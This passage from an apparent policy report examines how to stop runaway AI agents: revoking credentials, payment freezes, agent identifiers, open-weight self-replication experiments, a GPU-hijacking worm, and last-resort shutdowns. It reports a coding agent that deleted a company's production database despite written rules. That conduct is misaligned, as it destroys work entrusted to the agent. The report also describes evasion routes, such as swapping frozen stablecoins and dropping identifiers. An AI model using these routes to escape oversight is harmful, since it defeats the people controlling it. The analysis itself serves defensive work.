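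A short-lived token stops working unless the issuer renews it, whereas a permanent key works until somebody cancels it. Renewal is normally automatic, so somebody still has to notice that the agent is misbehaving, but after that the issuer only has to refuse the next renewal request. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, mentions products that issue temporary credentials to programs as they run.

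Revoking an agent's access gets harder when the agent shares it with other agents. *xChk* describes a scheme in which cancelling a person's original approval also cancels every permission derived from it. Without such a scheme, somebody has to trace each agent's credentials separately.

### Finding all fourteen

Responders usually have more than one credential to cancel. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents posted the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users. Suppose responders find and revoke each one with probability 0.95, and that success with one has no bearing on the others. The chance of catching all 14 is

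$$0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$$

If defenders had a 95% chance of finding each of the 14 credentials, they would miss at least one slightly more than half the time. The defenders against Conficker faced the same problem, because they had to block every one of the worm's domain names. For a 90% chance of finding all 14 credentials, defenders would need a 99.25% chance of finding each one. A second search that found 95% of whatever the first had missed would raise the chance of finding all 14 to about 97%.

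In practice the misses are unlikely to be independent, because several credentials can be missing from the same incomplete log. Responders would then find every credential more often than the formula predicts, but when they fail, they will probably miss several at once. Searching the same log again would turn up few of the missing ones.

Responders can avoid the search by cancelling every credential the agent might have seen. This breaks legitimate programs until their owners install new keys, but it is safer if the agent could do serious damage with a single remaining key. Responders should first remove the agent's ability to create credentials, or it may make new ones while they work.

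### PocketOS: one token, one call, nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host.

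The agent looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full control of the account. The agent used it to delete the live database, and apparently its backups, with one API call that took nine seconds. On Saturday, PocketOS's clients had no record of the customers who arrived to collect rental cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt bookings from payment records and emails.

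Crane blames Railway for offering no narrower tokens. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that the company did offer tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but admits that its process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a point, because those tokens limited where a program could act, while Crane also wanted to limit what it could do there. A project token covering the live service might still have allowed the deletion, but a token that could only change domains would have prevented it.

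PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive commands, and the agent later produced a text admitting that it had broken them. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls the text "revealing" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. The text is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain itself afterwards may just produce a plausible explanation. The deletion is better evidence that written rules can't replace limits on the token.

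Railway eventually recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the company keeps separate disaster backups and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. But Crane says that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

### When a delay protects better than a stop button

Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours, during which the customer could undo them, but its API did not. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated a week after the incident, announced the same delay for API deletions.

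A stop button would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the whole call took nine seconds. To prevent harm, people have to notice it and respond before it becomes final. A stop button only speeds up the response, and OpenAI's thirty-minute rule for pausing a flagged agent would have been 200 times too slow. The 48-hour delay gives people more time to respond by postponing the permanent loss. Crane was complaining to Railway within ten minutes, so with the delay he could probably have restored the database the same afternoon.

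Reversible actions therefore protect better when one quick step can do most of the damage and the service can delay that step. Deletion is easy to delay because few customers need their data gone at once. A bank could hold an unusual payment in the same way, though the delay would annoy more people. Crane asked instead for confirmations that an agent can't complete itself, such as a text message to a person. Those would stop the deletion before it began. But someone would have to answer every request, whereas with a delay someone has to act only when something has gone wrong, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

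A delay does nothing about stolen data, because nobody can recall a copy. It also does little about harm that builds up, such as a growing cloud bill or a flood of simulated visitors, where stopping the agent sooner reduces the damage. It fails if the agent's token can shorten the waiting period or empty the bin, so final deletion should require a credential that the agent doesn't have. A delay also helps only if somebody notices in time. The intrusion at Hugging Face began on a Saturday and lasted nearly 58 hours, longer than Railway's delay.

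### The six tests for accounts and credentials

| Test | Cloud account | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Does every copy need it? | No; the program can run on its operator's own computer | Needed for hosted models and most private services, but not for public web pages |
| How many parties hold it? | One company for each account, but many companies rent servers | The issuing service, and often the account's owner |
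| How fast can they close it? | API requests fail once the suspension takes effect; running machines may need a separate order | At the next lookup, or when a self-contained token expires |
| Collateral damage | Small on the agent's own account, severe on a victim's | Other programs using the same key stop |
| How easily can the agent replace it? | Easily, with another email address and payment method | Easily, if it can find or create another key |
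| Who may order closure? | The cloud company under its terms, or a court | The issuer or owner, or a court |

The PocketOS agent appears to have run on a developer's computer and acted on an account at Railway. Suspending the Railway account would have blocked further damage there, but it would also have cut PocketOS off from its own systems and left the agent's program running. Cancelling only the token the agent used would have protected the account with much less disruption, as long as the agent didn't find another.

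## Payment systems and agent identity

An agent usually needs an email address and a payment method to open a new cloud account, and the payment method is harder to replace. Researchers found the same weakness in the spam trade, where sellers could get new domain names and servers within hours but had trouble finding new banks.

### Three banks behind most spam

When someone buys online with a card, the shop passes the card details to its bank, called the acquiring bank. That bank uses a card network such as Visa to ask the customer's bank, called the issuing bank, to approve the payment. A shop can't take cards unless an acquiring bank will serve it.

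In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the services behind spam that had the fewest substitutes. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and traced them to shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software. The shops belonged to 45 affiliate programs, businesses that run the websites, take the payments and pay spammers a commission on each sale.

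The researchers then placed 120 orders, using a different prepaid Visa card each time, and the company that issued the cards gave them the payment records. Banks approved 76 of the orders, and the payments went to only 13 acquiring banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam, with each program weighted by the amount of spam advertising it rather than by its sales.

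| Resource | Concentration | Cost or time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar had sold almost 40% of the domains | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | The largest host served just over 10% of the domains | From about $30 a month |
| Bank accounts | Three banks served over 95% of the goods | Five days at the very least, often weeks |

The researchers kept ordering for another four months and saw only one new bank. They proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain payments to blacklisted acquiring banks. A few test purchases could update the blacklist faster than a seller could open a new account. Card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments this way.

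### What happened when accounts closed

Brand owners instead complained to the card networks. As Krebs on Security (2012) explains, the network warns the seller's bank, which investigates and may contest the complaint. If the bank doesn't contest it, it has to prevent further such sales or pay escalating fines.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programs for two years through 429 successful orders. They also learned the dates of about 170 complaints filed by brand owners. An account that drew a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. They then checked where each program's next payment went, and did the same for accounts that fell out of use without a complaint.

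| Next payment | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Through another bank | 69% | 45% |
| Through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| No further successful order | 21% | 18% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers to other banks, but they barely changed how often sellers stopped taking cards altogether. The effect differed between the two trades. Among software sellers, orders stopped working after 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints and after 8 of the 44 that did not. Among pharmacies, complaints made no visible difference, with orders stopping after 4 of 32 accounts with complaints and 26 of 141 without. One large software company had pursued every program and each new account the program opened, whereas the complaints against pharmacies were less thorough. The numbers are small, but they suggest that closing an account achieves little unless someone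 also goes after its replacement.

Even being forced to change banks was expensive for a seller. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

Some sellers adapted by telephoning new customers or demanding a scan of their identity card, to catch investigators making test purchases. This also drove away real customers, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. According to McCoy (2016), the companies processing these payments shared blacklists of suspected investigators. Other sellers labelled medicines as groceries or cosmetics, and one software seller ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency.

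Sellers who turned to Bitcoin mostly failed, because their customers didn't follow. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) reports the same pattern in the leaked records of vDOS, a service that flooded websites with traffic for a fee. After vDOS lost access to PayPal, customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

The spam precedent is a poor guide to agents, because an agent is usually the customer. Unfamiliar payment methods don't deter it, and if its operator has given it bitcoin, it can buy from any seller who accepts bitcoin. The company best placed to stop it is therefore the one that supplies its money. The precedent applies more directly to an agent that collects money, for example from scam victims.

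### Cards, mandates and stablecoins

An agent can pay by typing its owner's card number into a website, but then stopping the agent means cancelling the card. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced an alternative in which the network issues a token, a substitute for the card number that only one agent can use. The bank or the network can cancel the token, and the owner can keep using the card. Since issuing banks normally approve online purchases one at a time, the agent's next purchase would fail. The owner may also recover money the agent has already spent, because cardholders can dispute a payment for months afterwards.

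Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, has the user sign a mandate, a digital statement of what the agent may buy and for how much. The shop and the payment company can check the mandate, which could catch an agent buying something its owner never asked for. AP2 doesn't hold or move the money, so the power to freeze it stays with the bank or wallet company.

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, which lets buyers pay without an account with the seller. The name comes from the web status code 402, which means "payment required".

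1. The agent's program requests a paid page or service.
2. The server replies with a price and an address to pay.
3. The program signs a payment from its wallet and repeats the request.
4. The server, or a company acting for it, checks the payment, has it recorded on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and sends what the agent asked for.

The payment is usually in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital currency tied to the dollar. Its issuer, Circle, can block an address so that the coins there can't move. It did so in August 2022 to addresses that the US government had sanctioned for their links to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A block takes effect once the blockchain records it, within seconds or minutes. Identifying the agent's address takes longer, and Circle has generally waited for a court or government order. Meanwhile, the agent can move its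 coins to a new address, which costs almost nothing to create.

Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether in this way, because neither currency has an issuer. Whoever holds the private key to a wallet can spend what is in it. An exchange can freeze coins that customers deposit with it, but not coins that the owner or the owner's agent keeps. An agent can therefore prevent Circle from freezing its money by swapping its USDC for ether before Circle acts.

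| Payment method | Who can stop it | How fast | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card token for one agent | Issuing bank, card network or cardholder | At the next approval | Purchases on other cards |
| AP2 mandate | The bank or wallet company that supplies the money | Depends on the payment method | Sellers that don't ask for a mandate |
| USDC, including through x402 | Circle | Seconds or minutes after Circle acts | Coins already moved or swapped |
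| Self-held bitcoin or ether | Only the holder of the key | No outside freeze | Everything except coins sent to an exchange |

How soon cutting off an agent's money affects it depends on when it pays. With x402, the agent pays for each request, so freezing its wallet stops the next request. Cloud companies often bill after use. In the case InfoQ reported, cancelling the operator's card would have left the agent's oversized servers running until AWS noticed the failed payment and suspended the account.

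Small payments also need a limit on the total. An agent that pays one cent per request, ten times a second, makes 18,000 requests in half an hour and spends only $180. A cap on individual purchases would not block any of these payments.

Payment controls cannot stop an agent that spends nothing. No bank could have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face or the one that deleted PocketOS's database, because they relied on free services and credentials they had found. A bank can stop an agent that uses a stolen card, but only after somebody notices the theft, and it does so by cancelling the victim's card.

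### Signed requests and agent identifiers

Websites could also refuse a particular agent, whether or not it pays, if they could recognise it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed agent identifiers, which would show the other party in an interaction whether an AI agent is involved and which one.

Web Bot Auth is a method for proving such a claim. The company behind an agent creates a pair of matching digital keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Its software signs each web request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published one. Ordinary web requests also name the program that sent them, but any program can copy that name, while faking a signature requires stealing the secret key.

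A signature identifies whoever holds the key, which is usually a company. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests so that websites can confirm they came from that product. A website that blocked this key to stop one misbehaving agent would also block every other ChatGPT Agent user.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests a narrower identifier for each instance, roughly one user's session with an AI system. The identifier could link to the name of the company running the agent, a record of past incidents, and the identifiers of any other agents the agent had created. In one example, an agent that recommends things to its owner malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum blocks the agent's identifier and reports it to the company running the agent. After several reports about the same identifier, the company investigates and can shut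 the agent down. If each forum only cancelled the agent's API token, the agent could move on to a new forum, and nobody would connect the complaints.

A shared registry of identifiers could spare each forum in that example from having to discover the problem for itself. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss letting an issuer vouch for an agent with a certificate that the issuer could revoke, but they leave open whether there should be a registry and when a certificate should stop being valid. With a registry, a refusal could go like this.

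1. The company running the agent, or another authorised party, marks its identifier as revoked.
2. The agent sends a signed request to a bank.
3. The bank checks the signature and looks up the identifier.
4. The registry lists it as revoked, and the bank refuses the request.

If the bank checks a saved copy of the list to save time, it will keep accepting the agent until the next update, as happens with self-contained access tokens.

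### Agents that leave their identifier out

A revoked agent can bypass the registry by sending its requests without an identifier, as an ordinary visitor's browser does. Many agents already do something similar. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable names and internet addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as the Chrome browser and used home or local internet addresses, and BrowserUse's maker advertises that the agent browses "like a human."

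A website that wants to keep unidentified agents out therefore has to detect them. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, recorded 720 visits in which twelve people, six kinds of simple bot and three kinds of agent worked on shopping tasks. Programs trained on these records distinguished the three groups with an average accuracy of 95.8%. That is encouraging, but the study covered only three kinds of agent, and even a small error rate would turn away many people at a busy shop. Xu and Li also wrote reading puzzles that language models solved 96.5% of the time. The puzzles are meant to let agents in and keep simple scripts out, so they would also admit a runaway agent.

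The number of services that must require identifiers to stop an agent depends on what the agent needs. If its money is at one bank, only that bank has to refuse it. If it needs a server and 18 of 20 cloud companies check identifiers, it can rent from one of the other two. Chan and colleagues (2024) advise services to keep admitting agents without identifiers, perhaps with a limit on requests, and to reserve strict requirements for uses such as large payments and contacting people. That is reasonable for everyday use, but a revoked agent could still use most of the web, though more slowly.

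Another proposal would give agents their own entrance to a service, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. In an emergency, the service could close this channel while people kept using the normal entrance. To attract agents, the service could make the channel faster or allow more requests through it. The idea depends on agents choosing to use the channel, and a runaway agent that found it closed might try the human website.

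### Privacy and the power to refuse

Identifiers would create records of what people's agents do. A website could follow an agent across sessions, much as cookies track people now, and a government could force the company running the agent to name the user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this risk in both papers, and in the later one they add that losing anonymity could deter whistleblowers. Their main reply is that an identifier doesn't have to reveal a name. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and disclose it only when the law required, as internet providers do with their customers' details. An identifier could also show that a real person is responsible for the agent without saying who. These measures would keep names from websites, but attackers could still try to steal the intermediary's database.

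A second objection is that requiring identifiers could lock out people who run their own agents, or force them to use a large company's agent instead. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which automatically gives websites free security certificates, as a model for issuing identifiers to such people. But an agent that has just lost its identifier could get a new one the same way, and it is hard to see how one system could make identifiers easy to get and still keep that agent out for good. Tying each identifier to a verified person would make replacement harder, but it would reduce the privacy that the first reply was meant to protect.

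The organisations that vouch for agents may also do it badly. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. The sites it certified were on average less trustworthy than others. Detection could concentrate power as well. Xu and Li think companies that already see a large share of web traffic may have an advantage in building it.

### Working systems and written proposals

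By October 2026 parts of this were in use. Xu and Li report that Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, recognises registered bots and agents and can check signed requests. Stripe and PayPal let agents use their payment services through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect language models to tools. For years, Circle has used its power to freeze USDC. The format for signing web requests is a finished standard, while Web Bot Auth, which applies it to bots, began as a draft. Identifiers for single instances, a general registry and separate agent channels are still research proposals. The count of one signing agent in 30 covers products from 2025, so the number may have grown since.

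A specification can establish that a token or certificate is revocable and who may revoke it, but not that websites will check for revocation or that anyone will be on duty to order it. The card networks' contracts already allowed them to fine banks in 2010, yet Levchenko and colleagues concluded that any pressure on the banks was too weak to stop the sales. The rules began to hurt sellers after brand owners started making test purchases and filing complaints. Agent payment and identity schemes have even less of a track record, and neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the PocketOS deletion ended because somebody revoked an identifier or froze a payment.

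### The six tests for payments and identifiers

| Test | Payment method | Agent identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Does every copy need it? | Only copies that buy something | Only where services refuse agents without one |
| How many parties hold it? | Usually one bank or issuer; none for self-held bitcoin | One issuer, but each service has to check |
| How fast can they close it? | At the next card approval, or minutes after a stablecoin issuer acts | At the next lookup or list update |
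| Collateral damage | Small for an agent's own token, larger for a shared card or wallet | Small for one instance, large for a key that a whole product shares |
| How easily can the agent replace it? | Easily with a second card or wallet, harder without money | Easily, by leaving it out or getting another |
| Who may order closure? | The bank, network or owner; for stablecoins, the issuer, usually on a legal order | The issuer, or each service for itself |

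In the website-testing example, cancelling the agent's payment token would stop it from renting more servers that require payment in advance, but the twenty it already had would keep running. Revoking its identifier would help the hospital's booking page even less, because the simulated visitors are ordinary programs the agent started on those servers, and they don't carry an agent's identifier.

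## What is left when an agent runs on open weights

Refusing an agent's payments or its identifier affects only its dealings with other services. The model that chooses its actions may keep running, and if its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The agent still needs inference for every decision, but whether a company can refuse to provide it depends on where the model runs.

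### Four places to run a model

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, or on those of a cloud company the developer has chosen. The developer can ban one customer or withdraw the model from everyone.

An agent using an open-weight model on a commercial inference service also sends requests and pays for the answers, so the service can ban its account. But the model's developer usually has no control over the service, and other services often sell the same model. A banned agent can then continue with an identical model on another service, whereas an agent barred from a closed model has to switch to a different model, which may refuse the task or do it badly.

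An operator can also rent GPUs and install the model himself. The rental company can see that its machine is busy and how much data moves in and out, but normally not what the model reads or writes, so it can't search for canaries. The company can still switch the machine off, which stops the model at once.

A model running on hardware the operator owns needs only electricity, plus a network connection if the agent is to act beyond that hardware. An agent may also run on a machine it has hijacked, and the machine's owner will usually want to disconnect it after learning what is on it.

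| Measure | Closed model, developer's API | Open model, inference service | Open model, rented GPUs | Open model, owned or hijacked machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model from everyone | Works | Fails; other services have it | Fails | Fails |
| Refuse the agent's requests to the model | Works until it changes model | Works until it changes service | No outside provider | No outside provider |
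| Suspend the cloud account | Stops the agent's program if it runs there | Stops the agent's program if it runs there | Stops the model too | Useless on an owned machine; also hits the victim on a hijacked cloud server |
| Stop payment | Works if the operator pays | Works if the operator pays | Works, perhaps after a delay | No model bill to stop |
| Cancel credentials for other services | Works | Works | Works | Works |
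| Disconnect the agent's machine | Cuts it off from the model | Cuts it off from the model | Model may run on, but can't act outside | Model may run on, but can't act outside |
| Switch off the machine running the model | Hits other customers | Hits other customers | Rental company can do it | Owner can do it, once somebody finds the machine |

Cancelling credentials works equally well in all four arrangements, because the service that accepts them can reject them regardless of where the agent's model runs. Posting a message on a web page to stop an agent also requires no help from whoever runs the model, but *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* found that whether the message works depends heavily on which model the agent uses.

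### Light copies and heavy copies

Someone who builds an agent to spread between machines like a worm has to choose whether each copy carries its own model. A copy without one contains the agent's program, its instructions and some stolen keys for a model API. It is small and runs on almost any computer, but it needs a provider for every decision, and cancelling a key stops every copy that has no other key. If a copy carries its own model, no provider can cut it off, but it takes much longer to send and runs only on a machine with enough GPU memory.

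If a model has *P* parameters, each stored in *b* bits, then sending it over a link that carries *R* bits per second takes

$$t = \frac{P\,b}{R}$$

People often store parameters in fewer bits to shrink a model, with some loss of quality. A model with 35 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 17.5 gigabytes and takes 140 seconds to send over a link of one gigabit per second. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up a terabyte and takes about 2.2 hours to send over the same link.

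*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the size and rental cost of Qwen3.5-122B, a model between these two.

| What the copy carries | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Hardware to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, instructions and keys | Perhaps a few megabytes | Under a second | Almost any computer, plus a provider |
| 35 billion parameters at 4 bits | 17.5 GB | 140 seconds | One graphics card with 24 GB of memory |
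| Qwen3.5-122B, as tested | About 119 GB | 16 minutes | Two H100 cards, $5–8 an hour |
| A trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | At least 13 cards with 80 GB each |

The thirteen cards would hold only the weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so an operator would probably use two eight-card servers. The two servers would cost about $40–64 an hour at the H100 prices that Air and colleagues quote.

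Besides sending the model, the agent has to break into the new machine, install software and start the model. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Air and colleagues' experiments, while the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds.

A copy can also move without its model and download it on arrival. In some of the successful runs, the agent did this unprompted after working out that the weights were available on Hugging Face. Such a copy depends on a public website only until the download finishes. The site could refuse the download, but it would have trouble telling it from thousands of legitimate downloads of the same file.

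### Replication tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures whether they could copy themselves. Air and colleagues report that the success rate in its tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that the institute saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

These results don't mean that a model would succeed 60% of the time in real conditions. RepliBench, which the institute's researchers published in 2025, tests obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing them on new computers and staying in place there. It scores these abilities separately and doesn't test the whole sequence. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but a task counted as solved if any of ten tries succeeded. If the tries are independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten means only about a 7% chance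 on each. A model with a 50% chance of passing each of four stages, even with ten tries per stage, would get through all four about 6% of the time.

Air and colleagues, of the research group Palisade, tested the whole sequence. An agent had to break into a server through a flaw in its website, find login details, copy over the model and the agent's program, and start a working replica. They excluded runs in which the model refused the task.

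| Model | Hardware | Working replicas | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | Two H100s | 9 of 47 runs | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | One A100 | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open) | One A100 | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | API | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | API | 29 of 36 | 81% |

Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of its 124 runs, so safety training holds back an unmodified open model to some extent. But Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent, and anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse.

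A closed model can't access its own weights to copy them, so GPT-5.4 and Claude installed copies of Qwen instead. If a customer's agent used Claude to install Qwen on ten machines, Anthropic could stop the original agent by banning the customer's account, but the ten copies would keep running.

The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada and let it spread to prepared machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next machine through a different flaw. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then ended the test.

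### A worm that runs on stolen GPUs

The machines in that test all had GPUs. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that can also use machines without GPUs, because it combines heavy and light copies. When it takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs an open-weight model there. Copies on other machines send their requests to that model, as they would to a commercial provider, and switch to another hijacked GPU machine if the first goes down.

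The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4. It needed about five days to reach half the network because each target took hundreds of requests to the model. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded. The others failed mostly because the model wrote faulty code, but other copies of the worm later retried the same machines.

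The worm can exploit flaws its makers didn't know about. The researchers added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended, and gave the worm access to published information about those flaws. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching one flaw would therefore not keep the worm out of a machine that had another.

Disabling some of the infected machines would leave the rest working only if they could still reach a GPU machine, although Guan and colleagues say that the worm has no single point of failure and would survive the loss of any subset. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs, so disconnecting those five and blocking outside connections would have left the other copies without inference. The GPU machines are rather like a botnet's control servers, in that there are fewer of them than infected machines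 and they are more useful to find.

The experiment also didn't test the whole design at once. To save hardware, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs in all 15 runs. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm installed a working model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. In a full-scale outbreak, the copies might have had to wait for a few overloaded GPU machines, so five days may be too fast.

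Some familiar defences still work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists dividing a network into parts, cancelling credentials, isolating infected machines and patching. The test network had no internal divisions, so every machine could reach every other. Each machine's owner has to apply these measures, as administrators did against the Morris worm in 1988.

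### How far open models trail closed ones

An agent that did without a provider would also be much less capable if open models stayed years behind closed ones. Air and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of the lag for one task, copying onto a vulnerable server. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model available by early May 2026, succeeded in 33% of runs, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The open model therefore beat the best closed result from about six months earlier but fell well short of the best from three months earlier.

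This estimate probably overstates how well the open model compares with the closed models, which had to install the much larger Qwen3.5-122B and used different software. The samples are also small, so the difference between 16 successes in 48 runs and 6 in 37 could partly be chance.

The evidence that small models are improving is firmer. Qwen3.5-35B gained administrator access to the server in 9 of 25 runs but never produced a working replica. Its successor, with the same number of parameters, gained access in 25 of 31 runs and produced four replicas. An operator could therefore get a more capable agent on the same hardware just by downloading the newer model.

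### Does hardware still confine such agents?

One view is that agents of this kind remain confined because few machines can run them and few people can build them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. They didn't test this, because they told the agent which server to attack. Each server had one easy flaw, no defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. Guan and colleagues also put at least one flaw on every machine and used no security software. Their worm needed a purpose-built program, including tools for steps the model kept failing, and they have withheld its details.

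The opposing view is that these limits are weakening. Guan and colleagues used an unmodified model from 2025, so a newer one could probably do better with the same program. Air and colleagues used standard agent software without tuning it for the task. They also say Qwen3.6-27B runs on consumer-grade hardware, but they infer this from its size, and their tests used an A100, a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory.

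Growth depends heavily on the success rate. Suppose each copy makes one attempt an hour and always has a suitable target. If a share *s* of attempts succeeds, the expected number of copies after *n* hours is

$$(1+s)^n$$

At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, one copy would become a thousand in about a day. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 6% of the time at the third step of its own chain, and at that rate reaching a thousand copies would take nearly five days. Air and colleagues quote a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, so at either rate the agent could reach a thousand copies before defenders notice. But these estimates depend mostly on the assumption about targets, and neither experiment measured how many targets there are.

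A large copy of an agent can be noticeable when it arrives. A 100-gigabyte transfer followed by hours of intense GPU use would stand out at a hospital, but both are routine at AI companies, which own many of the GPUs such an agent would need.

The first view is more convincing about spread, at least for now, because both experiments removed the obstacles that would matter most outside a laboratory. It is much less convincing about a single agent that its operator wants to keep running. The shortage of vulnerable GPU servers doesn't affect that operator, who can rent an A100 for $1–2 an hour or buy a graphics card and not need a rental company.

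### Locating a copy and switching it off

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has an appendix on emergencies in which an AI system is already loose. The first task is to find the hardware it runs on, perhaps by tracing its internet address. Methods for recognising AI-written text might also help. Shutting down the hardware is fairly simple if the system occupies a few data centres, but finding every copy may be "effectively impossible" once it has spread to personal computers.

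The appendix also suggests ways to slow the spread, such as searching widely for security flaws before an attack and publicly urging people not to cooperate with a rogue system. It recommends fail-safes for the stock market, power grid and supply chains, so that damage in one place doesn't cascade. Fail-safes work even if nobody has found the agent.

For a system spread across personal computers, the appendix lists three last resorts for further research: shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and deploying cyber weapons widely. It doesn't claim that any of them would work.

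The paper also rates how ready various preventive measures are. Restricting the release of dangerous open models gets the top rating, meaning that no technical obstacle stands in the way. This says nothing about whether governments would agree to it, and it does nothing about weights that people have already downloaded. Three measures that could limit the use of downloaded weights get the lowest rating:

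- models that run only on particular hardware
- models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses
- monitoring or restricting personal computers and gaming cards

The paper expresses the hope that controls can leave consumer computers alone unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous AI needs very little computing power. Controls on data centres would miss a capable model that fits on one gaming graphics card.

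Finding the hardware also matters for the diplomatic response. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who or what was responsible, because that would shape how other countries responded.

### Three global last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three extreme measures in more detail. He chose measures that might reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumes an AI that has spread globally, or soon will, and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. Such an AI is far more dangerous than an agent that does harm while pursuing a task.

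A nuclear warhead exploding high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. The pulse is strong enough to be useful over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

The effect of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse on computers is uncertain. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres may provide similar protection. Nobody could measure the effect without setting off a pulse. The power grid would probably suffer more than the computers. That might cut off the AI's electricity, but it would also deprive people of the power and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

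**A global internet shutdown.** Vermeer considers three ways to do this, each aimed at a different part of the network.

| What to shut down | Who controls it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Routes announced by the largest carriers | Many companies, most of them probably outside the United States | A capable AI might find routes through smaller or private networks |
| The root servers at the top of the Domain Name System | 12 operators, nine of them American | Other servers keep copies for about a day, and software can use numeric addresses |
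| Exchange points and undersea cables | Over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 cables, active or planned | Private links and satellites would remain |

Carriers disconnected McColo by withdrawing its routes, but here they would have to withdraw nearly everyone's. Vermeer thinks the root servers may be a more manageable target, since the three operators outside the United States are in allied countries. He thinks the whole internet could not be physically disconnected quickly enough to help, though disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

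Slower connections would hinder an agent that copies its model weights more than one that copies only its instructions. At 10 megabits per second, sending the weights of Qwen3.5-122B would take about 26 hours, while sending a few megabytes of instructions would still take seconds.

Shutting down the internet would contain the AI without removing it. People would then have to find and delete every copy without using the internet, much as sites that disconnected during the 1988 Morris worm missed news of the repairs. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and factories would lose services they depend on.

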